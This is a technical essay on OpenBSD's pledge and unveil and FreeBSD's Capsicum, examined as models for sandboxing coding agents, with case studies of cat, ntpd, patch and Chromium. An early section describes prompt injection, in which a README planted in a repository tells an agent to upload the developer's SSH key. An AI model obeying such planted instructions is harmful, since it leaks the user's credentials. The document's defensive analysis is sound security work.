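# OpenBSD pledge and unveil and FreeBSD Capsicum as models for sandboxing coding agents

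## Self-imposed and externally imposed sandboxes

A sandbox is a limit that the operating system's kernel enforces on what a running program can do. The operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD each let a program sandbox itself, OpenBSD through two calls, pledge and unveil, and FreeBSD through a framework called Capsicum. The program starts with normal access, opens the files and network connections it needs, and then has the kernel permanently remove the rest of its access before it reads untrusted data. Programmers have adapted packet sniffers, decompression tools and web browsers to do this. Coding agents, which let a language model edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, face a similar danger from untrusted data. The widely used agents rely instead on an imposed profile, a list of allowed operations, paths or hosts that a launcher or an administrator applies to a program from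 outside.

### Processes and ambient authority

A process is a running program with its own memory. It can calculate within that memory, but to open a file, send a packet or start another program it must make a system call, a request to the kernel. Provos (2003), in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, observed that a program can make lasting changes to a machine only through system calls, which makes them a natural place to restrict what the program does.

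Suppose a user types `cat notes.txt` into a shell, the program that reads typed commands and runs them. The shell calls fork, which creates a copy of the shell's process. The copy calls execve, which replaces its program with cat. Then cat calls open with the name notes.txt. The kernel checks the file's permissions and, if they allow it, returns a file descriptor, a small number such as 3. From then on cat uses that number to refer to the file, and the kernel does not repeat the check. Child processes inherit descriptors through fork and usually keep them through execve. A process can also send a descriptor to another process over a local socket.

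When cat calls open, the kernel compares the file's permissions with the user account the process runs under. It does not consider which program made the call or why. The private key a developer uses to log in to servers over SSH is normally stored in a file that only its owner may read. But cat, the PDF viewer, the game and the package installer all run as that owner, so any of them can read the key. This is called ambient authority, the power a process has merely by running as a certain user, without presenting any token. In *Capsicum*, the 2010 paper that introduced the FreeBSD framework, Watson, Anderson and colleagues trace the problem to the purpose of file permissions, which were designed to protect users from each other and do little for a single application that handles many kinds of data on behalf of one user.

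A web browser is such an application. It reads HTML, scripts, images and video from every site its user visits, and a bug in the code that parses any of them could let an attacker reach everything the user can. Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, therefore runs as several processes. Renderer processes parse pages and execute their JavaScript, while the main browser process keeps the user's privileges and exchanges messages with them. A renderer starts with the same ambient authority as its parent, so the split achieves little by itself, but it gives each type of process a job narrow enough to do under tight restrictions. OpenBSD's clock daemon, ntpd, has the same structure on a smaller scale. Beck's *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD* lists one process that talks to time servers, another that looks up host names and a master that sets the clock, each under its own restriction.

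### What a coding agent is

A coding agent consists of a model, a harness and tools. The model is a neural network that takes in and produces text, and it cannot open files. The harness is ordinary software that passes the conversation to the model, finds tool calls in the model's output, checks them against the user's permissions, carries them out and adds the results to the conversation. The tools are the programs or functions that the harness runs to carry out these calls. They include a file search, an editor, often a web fetcher, and usually a shell, through which the model can run any command on the machine.

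All of this normally runs under the developer's own account, so the agent can read every file the user can read and reach every network address the machine can reach, as grith's blog post *Zero Ambient Authority* describes. grith sells a security proxy for coding agents, but its description follows directly from how Unix permissions work.

Much of the text the model reads comes from people other than the developer, including source files from cloned repositories, third-party library documentation, comments on bug reports, web pages and command output. The model receives this text alongside the developer's instructions and can't reliably distinguish the two. If a README contains an instruction to upload the user's SSH key, the agent may therefore follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

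The BSD mechanisms address a somewhat different attack. Taking over a packet sniffer requires a bug in its parser, but attacking an agent requires no bug in the harness. Because the harness's job is to run commands, it can work exactly as written and still start an upload program with the key as input. The harm then happens in a child program, separated by at least one fork and execve from any code the harness's developers could have restricted.

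### Four questions behind the word "voluntary"

People often describe pledge as voluntary or opt-in, but those terms combine four separate questions: who writes the policy, who applies it, when it takes effect, and whether child programs inherit it. The Linux developer Kees Cook pointed out in *evolution of seccomp* (kees, 2015) that pledge and seccomp, a Linux facility for filtering system calls, are both opt-in, because neither kernel requires programs to use them. Yet a launcher can set a seccomp filter for a program whose author has never heard of seccomp.

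A 2015 proposal illustrates the difference between self-imposed and externally imposed sandboxes. pledge was then called tame, and its designers intended programs to call it from their own source code. Evans (2015), an OpenBSD developer, wrote a command-line launcher for it, also named tame. Under `tame -w cp from to`, cp could overwrite an existing file but could not create a new one. The user chose the policy, and the launcher applied it before cp began to run. The policy also had to persist through the execve call that replaced the launcher with cp, or it would not have restricted cp. If cp's developer had instead put the call in cp's source code, the developer would have chosen the policy, and cp could have applied it after reading its arguments. That policy would also have had to allow new files, since copying usually creates one.

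| Mechanism | Who writes the policy | Who applies it | When it takes effect | Programs started later by execve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pledge in a program's source | The program's author | The program | When the program calls pledge | Start unpledged, unless the author set promises for them |
| unveil in a program's source | The program's author | The program | At the first call to unveil | See the whole file system again |
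| Capsicum's capability mode | The program's author | The program | When the program calls cap_enter | Stay in capability mode |
| seccomp filter set by a launcher | Whoever configures the launcher | The launcher | Before the program starts | Keep the filter |
| systrace, Provos's tool | A user or administrator, often from a recorded run | The systrace tool | From the program's start | Keep the parent's policy, or receive one of their own |

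A program's author knows what the program needs, while its user knows what today's task needs. Watson and colleagues note that a policy kept separate from the code can fall out of step with it. Capsicum avoids this by putting the policy in the code, but Watson and colleagues concede that this leaves no separate document for an auditor or analysis tool to examine. Cook accepted that a policy can fall out of step when a launcher filters a program that was not written for seccomp, but he still counted the ability to filter such programs as an advantage.

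A policy can be tighter if it takes effect after start-up. A profile that applies from the start has to permit everything the program ever does, including during start-up. Provos's sample systrace policy for a name server allows it to bind to the DNS port and to call chroot, which confines it to one directory. A server needs both permissions when it starts, but it keeps them afterwards. A program that restricts itself can do these things first and then give up the right to do them.

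Inheritance may matter most for an agent with a shell, because the shell starts a new program for nearly every command. According to OpenBSD's *pledge(2)* manual page, a program started through execve runs with no pledge unless its parent set execpromises, a second list of promises that applies to the next program. unveil has no such option because, according to OpenBSD's *unveil* manual page, the call exists to protect a program whose developer planned for it, and hiding parts of the file system from arbitrary programs is dangerous. In FreeBSD, by contrast, child processes inherit capability mode and cannot leave it, according to the *capsicum(4)* manual page. However, a shell in capability mode cannot start commands in the usual way, because the ordinary execve finds a program by its path and a process in capability mode cannot use paths.

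### What counts as a capability

In operating systems research, "capability" has a narrow meaning. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes a capability as something that both designates a resource and provides the authority to use it. It must also be unforgeable, so that a process can obtain one only by creating the resource or by receiving the capability from a holder. A file name is not a capability, because anyone can write down the path of an SSH key, and the kernel checks the user account to decide whether to open it. The paper uses the Unix open call as its example of ambient authority, since the caller chooses no credential and the request simply succeeds or fails.

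The distinction matters for confused deputy attacks, in which someone manipulates a program into misusing its own authority. In the classic example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file named BILL. A user gives BILL as the name of the output file, and the compiler uses its own permission to overwrite the billing records. If the compiler accepted an open file descriptor instead of a name, a user without access to BILL would have no descriptor to pass. A coding agent is in the compiler's position whenever text in someone else's repository names a file and the harness opens it with the developer's authority.

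Capsicum meets the strict definition by building on file descriptors. Miller and colleagues had judged ordinary descriptors to be nearly capabilities, but objected that file permissions govern the sockets over which processes exchange them. Watson and colleagues also found them too powerful, because a process holding a read-only descriptor can still change the file's permissions. Capsicum can therefore restrict a descriptor to a set of rights chosen from about 60, such as reading alone. Capability mode then cuts a process off from the file system and every other global namespace, leaving it only the access its descriptors give it and the sockets it already has. Both steps are necessary, because a process that restricts its descriptors but never enters capability mode can still open the SSH key by name.

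pledge and unveil do not provide capabilities. They subtract from ambient authority and leave the remainder working as before. A process that has kept the promises "stdio" (basic operations, including those on open descriptors) and "rpath" (reading files) still opens files by name, with the user account as the test, and the SSH key stays readable. unveil can hide the key by exposing only a project directory, but inside that directory names work as they always did. At its strictest, pledge comes close to capability mode in effect, since a process with "stdio" alone can use the descriptors it holds and, a few system files aside, open nothing new. Even so, pledge restricts kinds of operation for the whole process, whereas Capsicum can give each descriptor different rights.

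Linux also has flags called capabilities, but they are not capabilities in this sense. CAP_CHOWN, for example, doesn't designate a particular file; it lets a process change the owner of any file on the system.

### From systrace to unveil

Systrace, which Provos described in 2003, restricted programs from the outside. It compared each system call with a policy and permitted it, denied it or asked the user. It could also draft a policy by recording a training run, as long as the program and its data were harmless during that run. Tzanidakis noted in *Add an extra layer of security with systrace* that NetBSD and OpenBSD both included it by default.

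Linux gained seccomp in March 2005, according to *Pledge*, isopenbsdsecu.re's critical review of the OpenBSD defence. At first, seccomp let a process only read, write and exit, which was too little for most software. In 2012 developers proposed filters, small programs that the kernel runs to decide how to handle each system call, and these became the main way to use seccomp.

The University of Cambridge and Google introduced Capsicum in 2010 with a research prototype that covered three FreeBSD utilities and Chromium. FreeBSD 9.0 included the kernel support, but Edge (2012), in *Capsicum*, reported that the support was still experimental and that no applications in the release used it.

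Theo de Raadt, the founder of OpenBSD, proposed tame in July 2015. *Tame et OpenBSD* (patrick_g, 2015) summarizes his objections to the alternatives. He said that using Capsicum meant rewriting much of the program, and that approaches like systrace lacked granularity. He was more dismissive of seccomp's filters: "So you need to write a program to observe your program". Cook replied that a seccomp filter normally sits in the program's own source, just as a pledge does, and that a library could reproduce pledge on Linux by sorting system calls into categories.

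If Cook was right, pledge's advantage lay mostly in its interface, and at least one practitioner's experience suggests the same. BCHS's *why pledge(2)* is by a developer who had worked with systrace, seccomp, Capsicum and Apple's equivalent. Writing a policy for those took so much trial and error that the developer sometimes gave up before starting.

According to its manual page, the *tame* call first appeared in OpenBSD 5.8. De Raadt renamed it pledge in October 2015, and it shipped under that name in OpenBSD 5.9 on 29 March 2016. In the release announcement, OpenBSD (2016) reported that 453 of the 707 programs in the base system already used it. OpenBSD 6.0, released on 1 September 2016, removed systrace, which OpenBSD (2016) listed as a security improvement. Cook reviewed pledge in 2015 and praised its list of permitted paths. The current call has no such list, and programs instead restrict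 paths with unveil, which first appeared in OpenBSD 6.4.

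## pledge and unveil in OpenBSD's own programs

OpenBSD's developers keep the kernel, the C library and several hundred programs in one source tree. They have added pledge to most of the programs and unveil to dozens. The programs range from cat, whose source file has 237 lines, to network daemons made up of several processes.

### What a promise permits

A program that calls pledge passes two strings. The first is a space-separated list of promises, each naming a group of operating system functions the program can keep using. The second, execpromises, affects only programs it starts later. Passing NULL for either string leaves that setting unchanged. According to OpenBSD's current manual page, there are about three dozen groups, and the process loses every group it doesn't list. An empty string leaves only the call that ends the process, which is enough for a process that just calculates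 on memory it shares with another one.

These are the promises that matter most for utilities, browsers and agents:

| Promise | What the process can still do |
|---|---|
| stdio | Use the descriptors it already holds, allocate memory, create pipes, read the clock |
| rpath | Look up paths and open files for reading |
| wpath | Open files for writing |
| cpath | Create and remove files |
| inet | Open internet sockets, connect and listen |
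| dns | Look up host names |
| proc | Fork, and send signals to other processes |
| exec | Run another program through execve |
| prot_exec | Make memory executable, as a just-in-time compiler must |

A promise usually covers many system calls. "stdio" alone allows 71, because ordinary C library functions depend on them and OpenBSD's developers consider them generally safe. For some calls the kernel also checks the arguments. A process with only "stdio" can use sendto on a socket that is already connected, but it cannot name a new destination. A process with "dns" but not "inet" can look up a host's address but cannot connect to it. The kernel can distinguish lookups from other traffic because the C library gives its lookup sockets a special type, SOCK_DNS, and uses them only on port 53.

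After its first call to pledge, a process can no longer set the system clock, make memory executable or create setuid programs, which run with their owner's privileges, unless one of its promises specifically allows that action.

Later calls to pledge can only remove promises. A process with "stdio rpath" can reduce itself to "stdio", but if it then asks for "rpath" again, the call fails. An attacker who takes over the process can't add promises either.

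### What happens when a program breaks a promise

If a process without "inet" tries to open an internet socket, the kernel normally kills it with SIGABRT, which the process cannot catch in this case, and saves a copy of its memory for debugging if it can. The tool lastcomm, which lists finished commands, marks the process with a "P". A few forbidden requests don't kill the process. For example, trying to open the protected password database only returns a permission error.

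Beck presented it as a feature that pledge kills a process for making a forbidden call instead of returning an error. A bug in iked, OpenBSD's key-exchange daemon, illustrates why. According to flak's *going full pledge*, a 2015 blog post by an OpenBSD developer, one iked process was confined to a directory and tried to open /etc/protocols to look up a protocol's name. The attempt failed, so iked printed a number instead, and nobody noticed. Once pledge made the same attempt fatal, the developers found the bug and moved the printing code into another process. Killing the process also gives an attacker less room to experiment, since the first forbidden call ends the attack.

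The drawback is that debugging becomes harder. Landry Breuil, who spoke in 2022 about sandboxing Firefox on OpenBSD, found the mechanism a bit "raw", according to isopenbsdsecu.re. The program either died or misbehaved, and he had only the system-call tracer ktrace to help him find out why.

If a program includes the promise "error", forbidden calls return ENOSYS, the error code for a system call that does not exist, instead of killing the program. With "error", a pledge call that requests promises the process has already lost reports success but has no effect. This helps when a parent has set execpromises for a program that later requests more than the parent allowed. However, the return value doesn't show that the program received less than it requested.

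### How unveil limits the file system

pledge can remove a process's ability to write files, but it cannot permit writing in one directory and forbid it in another. unveil can. The first call, for instance `unveil("/tmp", "rwc")`, hides the whole file system except the path it names. Further calls can make more paths visible. The letters stand for reading (r), writing (w), executing (x), and creating and removing (c). They correspond to pledge's file promises, and an operation has to satisfy both mechanisms.

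OpenBSD's disk checker, fsck, uses both pledge and unveil. Hill's *OpenBSD, pledge(), and unveil()* reproduces the calls. fsck unveils /dev with "rw", /etc/fstab with "r" and /sbin with "x", then pledges "stdio rpath wpath disklabel proc exec". If it tries to write to /etc/fstab, it gets EACCES (permission denied), because the path is visible but lacks the "w" permission. If it tries to open a file in a user's home directory, it gets ENOENT (no such file). It can run programs from /sbin, but they start without fsck's limits.

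When several unveiled paths match, the most specific one applies. A program that unveils "/" with "r" and "/tmp" with "rwc" can read everywhere but write only under /tmp. The more specific path can also have stricter permissions, so a program could make a project directory writable and a subdirectory inside it read-only.

Hill gives an example of a bug whose damage unveil can limit. A function adds "/tmp/" to the front of a file name it receives and writes to that path. If the name is "../etc/passwd", the function writes to the system's user list instead. If the program has already unveiled only /tmp, that write fails, even though the bug is still there. Hill's code grants only "rw", so by the manual page's definitions the function could overwrite existing temporary files but not create new ones, which also requires "c".

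According to OpenBSD's manual page, the kernel records an unveiled directory as it was at the time of the call. If that directory is deleted and recreated under the same name, the process cannot see the new one. A build tool that unveiled its output directory and then recreated it would lose access to it. For ordinary files, the kernel records the name within the parent directory, so a replacement file stays visible. The manual page warns that programs behave badly when files unexpectedly disappear, and advises unveiling whole directories in many cases.

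unveil itself can still see the entire file system after the first call, because a program may need to add more paths. Until the program locks the list, an attacker who controls it can add paths too. A program locks the list by calling unveil with two NULL arguments or by calling pledge without the promise "unveil". fsck's pledge does the latter.

### cat, line by line

The program cat copies files to standard output. OpenBSD's commit log shows that de Raadt restricted it on 3 October 2015, when the call was still named tame, and described the promises "stdio rpath" as obvious. The control flow in OpenBSD's *cat.c* (2022) is as follows, without the error checks:

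```c
pledge("stdio rpath", NULL);
/* read the command-line options */
if (argc == 0) {            /* no file names given */
    pledge("stdio", NULL);
    cat_file(NULL);         /* copy standard input */
} else {
    /* for each name: open the file, copy it, close it */
}
```

cat makes its first pledge call before it looks at any of its arguments. If the call fails, cat prints an error and exits rather than run unrestricted. After the call succeeds, cat reads its options, such as `-n` for numbering lines.

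If the user names no files, cat copies only standard input. Its parent process has already opened that descriptor, so cat doesn't need to open anything by name, and the second pledge call removes "rpath" before cat reads any data.

If the user names files, cat keeps "rpath" until it exits. With two files, it opens the second only after copying the first, so it still needs "rpath" after it has started reading. Explanations of pledge sometimes simplify this. Hill's slides, for example, show a version of cat, labeled as simplified, that opens one file and drops to "stdio" before reading it.

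The difference would matter if cat had a bug that let a malicious file take control of it. The attacker could not open anything else in Hill's version, but in the real program could open the user's SSH key and copy it to standard output. According to OpenBSD's 2015 slide on cat, the pledge limits it to opening existing files for reading, so the attacker still could not open a socket, write to a file by name or start another program. But the key would reach whatever reads cat's output, which would be the harness and then the model if a coding agent had run the command.

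cat could close this gap by unveiling each file named on the command line before it opened the first one. A very long list of files might then exceed the number of paths that unveil allows per process.

### Promises that differ by task and by process

nc is a general-purpose tool for network connections that can act as a client or a server over several protocols. No single short list of promises would fit all of these uses. It therefore starts with a generous pledge and reduces it once it has read its options and knows what the user wants. For an ordinary TCP connection it ends up with "stdio inet". Beck compares nc to a Swiss army knife and calls this "a different pledge for each blade". A profile imposed before nc starts could do the same only if the launcher also interpreted nc's options.

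unveil is harder to apply to nc, because the program may not know its paths in advance. In one mode, nc acts as a server on a local socket and replies to a client through a second socket, whose path it learns only when the client makes contact. The developers had added an unveil for that mode, and in January 2020 they found that it was wrong. According to OpenBSD's revision log, they removed it and added a restrictive pledge after the connection instead.

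Each process in the clock daemon ntpd has its own promises, and the developers moved work between processes to reduce them. ntpd checks the time it receives from time servers against the time reported by HTTPS servers, which it fetches using separate "constraint processes". In October 2015, the process that talks to time servers started the constraint processes itself, so it needed "stdio inet proc". De Raadt (2015) argued in a commit message that the master process should start them instead, which would improve both accuracy and security. In Beck's 2018 slides, the process that talks to time servers has only "stdio inet".

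The master now has more promises than the single one, "settime", that Beck's slides list for it. In OpenBSD's *ntpd.c*, the master unveils the file of trusted certificates for reading and ntpd's own program file for execution, then pledges "stdio rpath inet settime proc exec id". De Raadt explained most of these promises in another commit message. The master uses "rpath" to load certificates, "proc" to create constraint processes, "id" to confine them to a directory and run them under another user account, "inet" for their HTTPS connections and "settime" to adjust the clock. The more restricted process handles the time servers' packets.

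The master regularly updates a file that records how far the computer's clock drifts, but it does not need "wpath" to do so. It used to reopen the file for each update, until De Raadt changed it to open the file once, keep the descriptor and return to the beginning before each write. Since "stdio" covers writing to an open descriptor, the master can update this file but cannot open any other for writing. Capsicum's capability mode requires the same approach for every file.

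patch, which applies a file of changes to source code, needed a larger redesign. When patch received changes in one old format, it ran the text editor ed to apply them. ed can run shell commands, so a malicious file of changes could execute programs unless patch recognized and rejected the commands. In 2015 patch failed to do so, and OpenBSD had to issue a security fix. As *going full pledge* recounts, the work of adding pledge led the developers to have patch carry out the editing commands itself, without starting ed. OpenBSD's slide on patch from that year lists broad file access but neither "proc" nor "exec". The blog post argues that a systrace policy would probably not have helped, since the custom then was to allow whatever a program normally did, and patch normally ran ed.

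Redesign can remove far fewer privileges from a shell. OpenBSD's shell, ksh, has to start programs and create files, so its developers could remove little except network access. *going full pledge* gives the example of a web server that runs ksh scripts inside a confined directory. An attacker who exploited a bug in ksh could run the few programs in that directory but could not open a socket from ksh itself. A coding agent's shell usually has far more programs available, including ones that open sockets.

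### The removal of tmppath

In March 2026 OpenBSD removed the "tmppath" promise, which had given programs limited access to temporary files. It was the first removal in years to affect software outside the base system. De Raadt's commit message, OpenBSD (2026), begins "pledge 'tmppath' goes away because it sucks." He explains that he and Beck invented unveil after failing to extend the tmppath mechanism to general use. Because unveil turned out so different, replacing tmppath looked complicated, and the old promise remained. When the developers finally tried, they removed it from the base system within two weeks and fixed the 18 ports, or third-party packages, that used it.

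Programs that need temporary files now usually unveil /tmp with "rwc", unveil "/" with "r" or something similar, and pledge "rpath wpath cpath". If a program still passes "tmppath" to pledge, the call fails with EINVAL. Many programs treat a failed pledge as fatal, as cat does, so an old copy would exit at startup. The developers therefore changed the programs first. *023_tmppath.patch* (2026) removed the promise from ldconfig before the kernel stopped accepting it. OpenBSD released the kernel change as a security fix on 4 March and told users to adapt and rebuild affected ports before rebooting.

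The same fix tightened another exception. C library functions sometimes need system files that the program itself has no reason to open, such as the time zone file used to print the local time. pledge used to let any code in the process open these files, even without "rpath". David Leadbeater, whose report prompted the fix, had found problems in how the kernel checked the files' paths. De Raadt compared one problem to a race in which a path changes between the check and its use. The kernel now also rejects paths that start in the time zone directory but use ".." to leave it.

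OpenBSD 7.9, released on 19 May 2026, replaced the exception with a separate system call, __pledge_open, which only the C library can use. It opens a short list of files, including time zone data, the user database and the settings for host name lookups, even when unveil hides them from the program. According to the release announcement, OpenBSD (2026), the program cannot change the files through the resulting descriptors or pass the descriptors to another process.

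Alfredo Ortega soon found a way around the new restriction, according to isopenbsdsecu.re. An attacker with root access can place symbolic links in the time zone directory, and a restricted process can then read the files they point to. In March, de Raadt had written that the kernel need not consider such links because root does not put them there. Ortega's method breaks that assumption, but it requires root access, so it is of little use to an attacker who has only taken over a restricted program.

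### Is pledge a coarser seccomp?

Cook described pledge in 2015 as the same idea as seccomp with less granularity. A seccomp filter can allow or refuse each system call separately, and it can kill the process, send a signal, notify a tracer or return an error code. pledge has about three dozen groups of system calls and two responses to most violations. A seccomp filter for cat could allow only the calls that cat makes, while pledging "stdio rpath" leaves more than 70 available.

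Each extra system call lets a hijacked program reach more kernel code, which may contain bugs. A tighter filter would therefore protect the kernel better, but it would not protect the SSH key from cat. A seccomp filter cannot check which path a program passes to open, so any filter that lets cat open files for reading also lets it open the key.

In some respects, pledge makes finer distinctions than seccomp did. Cook called argument inspection a weak point of seccomp. He also noted that it was difficult to determine in a Linux filter why a program was using a socket, and thought something like SOCK_DNS would be useful. OpenBSD can make that distinction because its C library labels the socket and its kernel recognizes the label.

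A commenter who signed as djm argued under Cook's post that the important part of pledge is an implied contract between the C library and the kernel. A program that pledged "stdio" must keep working even if a new version of a library function uses a different system call. OpenBSD's developers can change the library and the kernel together. On Linux, separate projects maintain them, and a filter that lists individual calls can break when the library changes.

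OpenBSD's main answer is that developers will actually use a simple interface. Beck's slides describe pledge as easy to learn and easy to add to a program, and isopenbsdsecu.re, which is often critical of OpenBSD, considers the lost granularity a small sacrifice for that ease. Cook partly agreed, acknowledging that seccomp's fine granularity might be why only a few Linux programs, such as Chrome and vsftpd, had adopted it by then. *Threadbox* (2025) reviews research that supports this explanation. Some developers used seccomp to imitate pledge's simpler model, and some participants in a usability study wrote filters that allowed more calls than their programs needed, so a mechanism with finer controls can produce a looser sandbox.

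Cook had also said that Linux could offer the same interface. In 2022, justine released a version of pledge for Linux that uses the same promise names. Its example for the editor Emacs includes the promise "tmppath", which OpenBSD has since removed.

### Adoption inside and outside OpenBSD

Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari (2026), in *A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils*, tested the claim about ease of use by tracking the two calls through 19 OpenBSD releases. Developers had added the calls to many programs and libraries before the calls first appeared in official releases. Adoption then grew roughly linearly, with much of it in /usr/bin and /usr/sbin, the directories for general commands and system administration. Programs most often requested standard input and output from pledge and read access from unveil, but together they used pledge's full range of promises.

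The size of a program correlated only weakly with the number of calls it made, so a large program doesn't necessarily need many more than a small one. Ruohonen and colleagues concluded that this kind of sandboxing is not necessarily as troublesome to adopt as the literature has often suggested.

However, the number of calls is a poor measure of how tight each restriction is. In December 2019 isopenbsdsecu.re searched the source code for pledge calls that let a program both use the network and write or create files, and found 29. The call in cvs, a version-control program, had eleven promises, including "exec" and "inet". The search overstates the problem somewhat, because it examined single lines and would miss a call to unveil a few lines earlier. For example, it lists ftp and bgpctl, which Beck had named among the programs that used unveil in 2018. Still, a program like cvs counts as using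 pledge even though its promises allow most of what an attacker would want to do.

The people who added these calls also maintain the kernel, the C library and the programs. When pledge exposed a problem in patch, they could redesign patch, and when tmppath caused problems, they could change every program in the base system that used it. Developers elsewhere usually control only their own program. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) examined all the packages of four open-source operating systems for use of seccomp, Landlock (another Linux sandboxing facility), Capsicum, pledge and unveil. Fewer than 1% used any of them directly, although many more did so indirectly. The two studies measured different things, but the gap suggests that pledge succeeded in OpenBSD's base system in good part because the same people maintain the whole system.

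Cook's other objection, that pledge is opt-in, still holds. OpenBSD's developers aim to leave few programs unrestricted, and they are still adding the calls after eleven years. OpenBSD's *-current Changelog* shows that they have added both calls to ypbind, ypmatch and several other programs since version 8.0, the release current in November 2026. OpenBSD Journal (2026) reported that a change in November gave the process viewer top an option that lets users see which running processes use pledge and unveil.

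Large programs from other projects are harder to cover this way. According to isopenbsdsecu.re, OpenBSD's developers probably can't keep extensive patches to such software up to date, and the alternative would probably be rules so broad that they achieve little. Breuil's experience with Firefox partly supports this concern. Mozilla accepted his changes into Firefox, so they didn't have to be maintained as separate patches, but he described the resulting promises as "somewhat wide". He attributed much of the difficulty to code that its developers had not originally written with sandboxing in mind.

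## Chromium on OpenBSD

Chromium is a much harder test for pledge and unveil than cat or ntpd. It had about five million lines of code, not counting the JavaScript it downloads, according to OpenBSD's slides from a 2018 conference. That year, while unveil was still unfinished, Beck used Chromium as the test of its design: "We know it's right when we can do chrome." The port now uses both calls. According to the readme in openports.pl's *The www/chromium port*, pledge limits the system calls each category of process can make, and unveil limits the files it can reach.

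Most of the sandbox is in sandbox_openbsd.cc, a file that the OpenBSD port adds to Chromium's source. Robert Nagy, an OpenBSD developer, maintains the port. FreeBSD's ports collection contains a 400-line copy of the file from July 2025 because the two systems share a set of patches.

### Preparation

Each Chromium process restricts itself by calling the function InitializeSandbox. In outline, the July 2025 version works like this:

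```
InitializeSandbox(type):
    if the user passed --no-sandbox: return
    prepare for this type of process
    limit data memory (except in the main process)
    run this type's own setup function, if it has one
    unless the user passed --disable-unveil: SetUnveil(type)
    SetPledge(promises for this type)
```

The preparation step collects information that the process can't get later. Every process looks up the amount of memory, the number of processors and the processor's model name. A related patch in FreeBSD's collection stores values such as the memory size in variables, under the comment "pledge(2)", so that the process doesn't have to query the kernel again.

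The main process also sets up the user's certificate database in ~/.pki, which "won't work after unveil(2)", according to a comment in the source. It then initializes its cryptography library and creates the browser's cache directory and ~/.local/share/applications if they are missing. Both directories must exist before the process calls unveil on them, because unveil records a directory as it is at the time of the call.

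A renderer loads the system's font configuration so that it can display text, and after that it no longer needs to read the configuration files. A profile imposed by a launcher would have to leave those files readable for as long as the renderer ran.

### Promises and paths for each type of process

After preparing, the process calls unveil and then pledge. In the July 2025 source, both sets of limits depend on the type of process. If Chromium reads the limits from a configuration file in /etc/chromium, the table gives the file's name.

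| Process | Promises | Visible paths |
|---|---|---|
| Main browser process | Listed in pledge.main | Listed in unveil.main |
| Renderer | stdio rpath flock prot_exec recvfd sendfd ps | /dev/null |
| GPU, and AI models that run on the device | stdio drm inet rpath flock cpath wpath prot_exec recvfd sendfd tmppath unix | Listed in unveil.gpu |
| Plug-ins | stdio rpath prot_exec recvfd sendfd | /dev/null |
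| Network | Listed in pledge.utility_network | Listed in unveil.utility_network |
| Audio | Listed in pledge.utility_audio | Listed in unveil.utility_audio |
| Video capture | Listed in pledge.utility_video | Listed in unveil.utility_video |
| Utility and service processes | stdio rpath cpath wpath fattr flock sendfd recvfd prot_exec | /dev/null |
| Any other type | No pledge call, only a logged error | /dev/null |

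Chromium calls the main process's type kNoSandbox, but the OpenBSD port restricts that process too. The row for plug-ins is already out of date. In December 2025, Nagy updated a copy of the file for a variant of Chromium without Google's services, and that copy no longer handles plug-ins separately (Nagy 2025, *www/ungoogled-chromium*).

Some Chromium processes have gained promises since Beck listed them in 2018. The GPU process then had five: "stdio", "drm" for the graphics hardware, "prot_exec", "recvfd" and "sendfd". By July 2025 it had twelve, and an attacker who took it over could open internet connections directly. The utility process gained "flock" and "prot_exec", while the renderer kept the same seven promises.

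unveil makes some of the broader promises nearly empty. A utility process has "cpath" and "wpath", so pledge would let it create and write files anywhere the user can. But the only path it can see is /dev/null, the device that discards whatever a program writes to it, and the source unveils that path for reading only. The promises would matter again if a user started the browser with --disable-unveil.

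### The renderer's seven promises

The renderer is the most exposed Chromium process. "stdio" covers the descriptors it uses to exchange messages with the other processes. "rpath" would let it read files, but unveil limits it to opening /dev/null. "flock" lets it lock files, which a comment in the source says the SQLite database library needs.

"recvfd" and "sendfd" let the renderer receive and send file descriptors over local sockets. If the renderer needs a file, a process with more access can open it and pass the descriptor to the renderer. The renderer can then read that file but can't open others by name. In this respect the port uses descriptors much as Capsicum does, but without separate rights for each one.

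"ps" lets the renderer get information about running processes, as the ps command does. Its purpose is the least obvious of any item on the list, and the source doesn't explain it. A hijacked renderer could use "ps" to learn what else the user is running.

The JavaScript engine, V8, needs "prot_exec" because it compiles parts of scripts into machine code while the page is open, so that they run faster. It writes that code into memory and then has to ask the kernel to make the memory executable. Without "prot_exec", the kernel would kill the renderer when V8 made that request.

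This promise may let an attacker who takes over a renderer place new machine code in its memory and run it, instead of having to piece an attack together from code already there. The new code still cannot open an internet socket, start a program or write to a file by name, because the renderer lacks the "inet", "exec" and "wpath" promises.

### Why pledge left the SSH keys within reach

When Beck presented his slides in 2018, the renderer had the same promises but no unveil, so "rpath" let it open any file the user could read. Beck pointed out that pledge takes away system calls but not access to the file system, so Chrome "could still go after my ssh keys". A hijacked renderer could also send a stolen key off the machine without "inet", because renderers normally ask the browser to load addresses and the key could be put into such a request.

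OpenBSD's daemons often solve this with chroot, which only a program that starts with root privileges can call. Chrome starts as an ordinary user, but it can call unveil without root privileges.

According to the conference slides from later in 2018, Chrome could no longer read the .ssh directory and could see only Downloads and Uploads in the user's home directory. This is slightly simplified, because the browser also needs its own settings and cache. The protection covers the main process as well as the renderers, so a bug that let an attacker open files of their choosing through the main process would not expose the SSH keys in .ssh.

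Users lose some convenience in return. To attach a document to an email on a website, a user must first copy it into a directory the browser can access, because the file dialog is part of the browser and cannot browse the rest of the disk. Another patch in FreeBSD's collection therefore makes the dialog start in a directory known to be available whenever unveil is active.

Hardware and new features also need their own exceptions. To make cameras work, OpenBSD's developers had to give the main process another promise and unveil /dev/video. In January 2026, stein (2026) welcomed a change that let Chromium play copy-protected video through OpenWV, a free replacement for Google's decryption module (openports.pl, *The multimedia/openwv port*). The Chromium port now installs a sixth list of paths, unveil.cdm, probably for this purpose, since CDM stands for content decryption module.

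### The configuration files

The files in /etc/chromium are plain text. Each line of an unveil file contains a path and a set of permission letters. The program replaces "~" with the user's home directory, and it can take a path from an environment variable whose name begins with "XDG_", the usual prefix for variables that name settings and cache directories. An administrator who wanted the browser to read local web pages could add this line to unveil.main:

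```
/var/www/htdocs r
```

The readme uses that directory as its example and tells administrators to merge their changes with the new default files whenever they update the port.

Chromium reads the promises in a pledge file line by line and passes each line to pledge. Since later calls can only remove promises, a second line cannot extend the first. Chromium passes NULL as pledge's second argument, so it sets no execpromises for the programs it starts.

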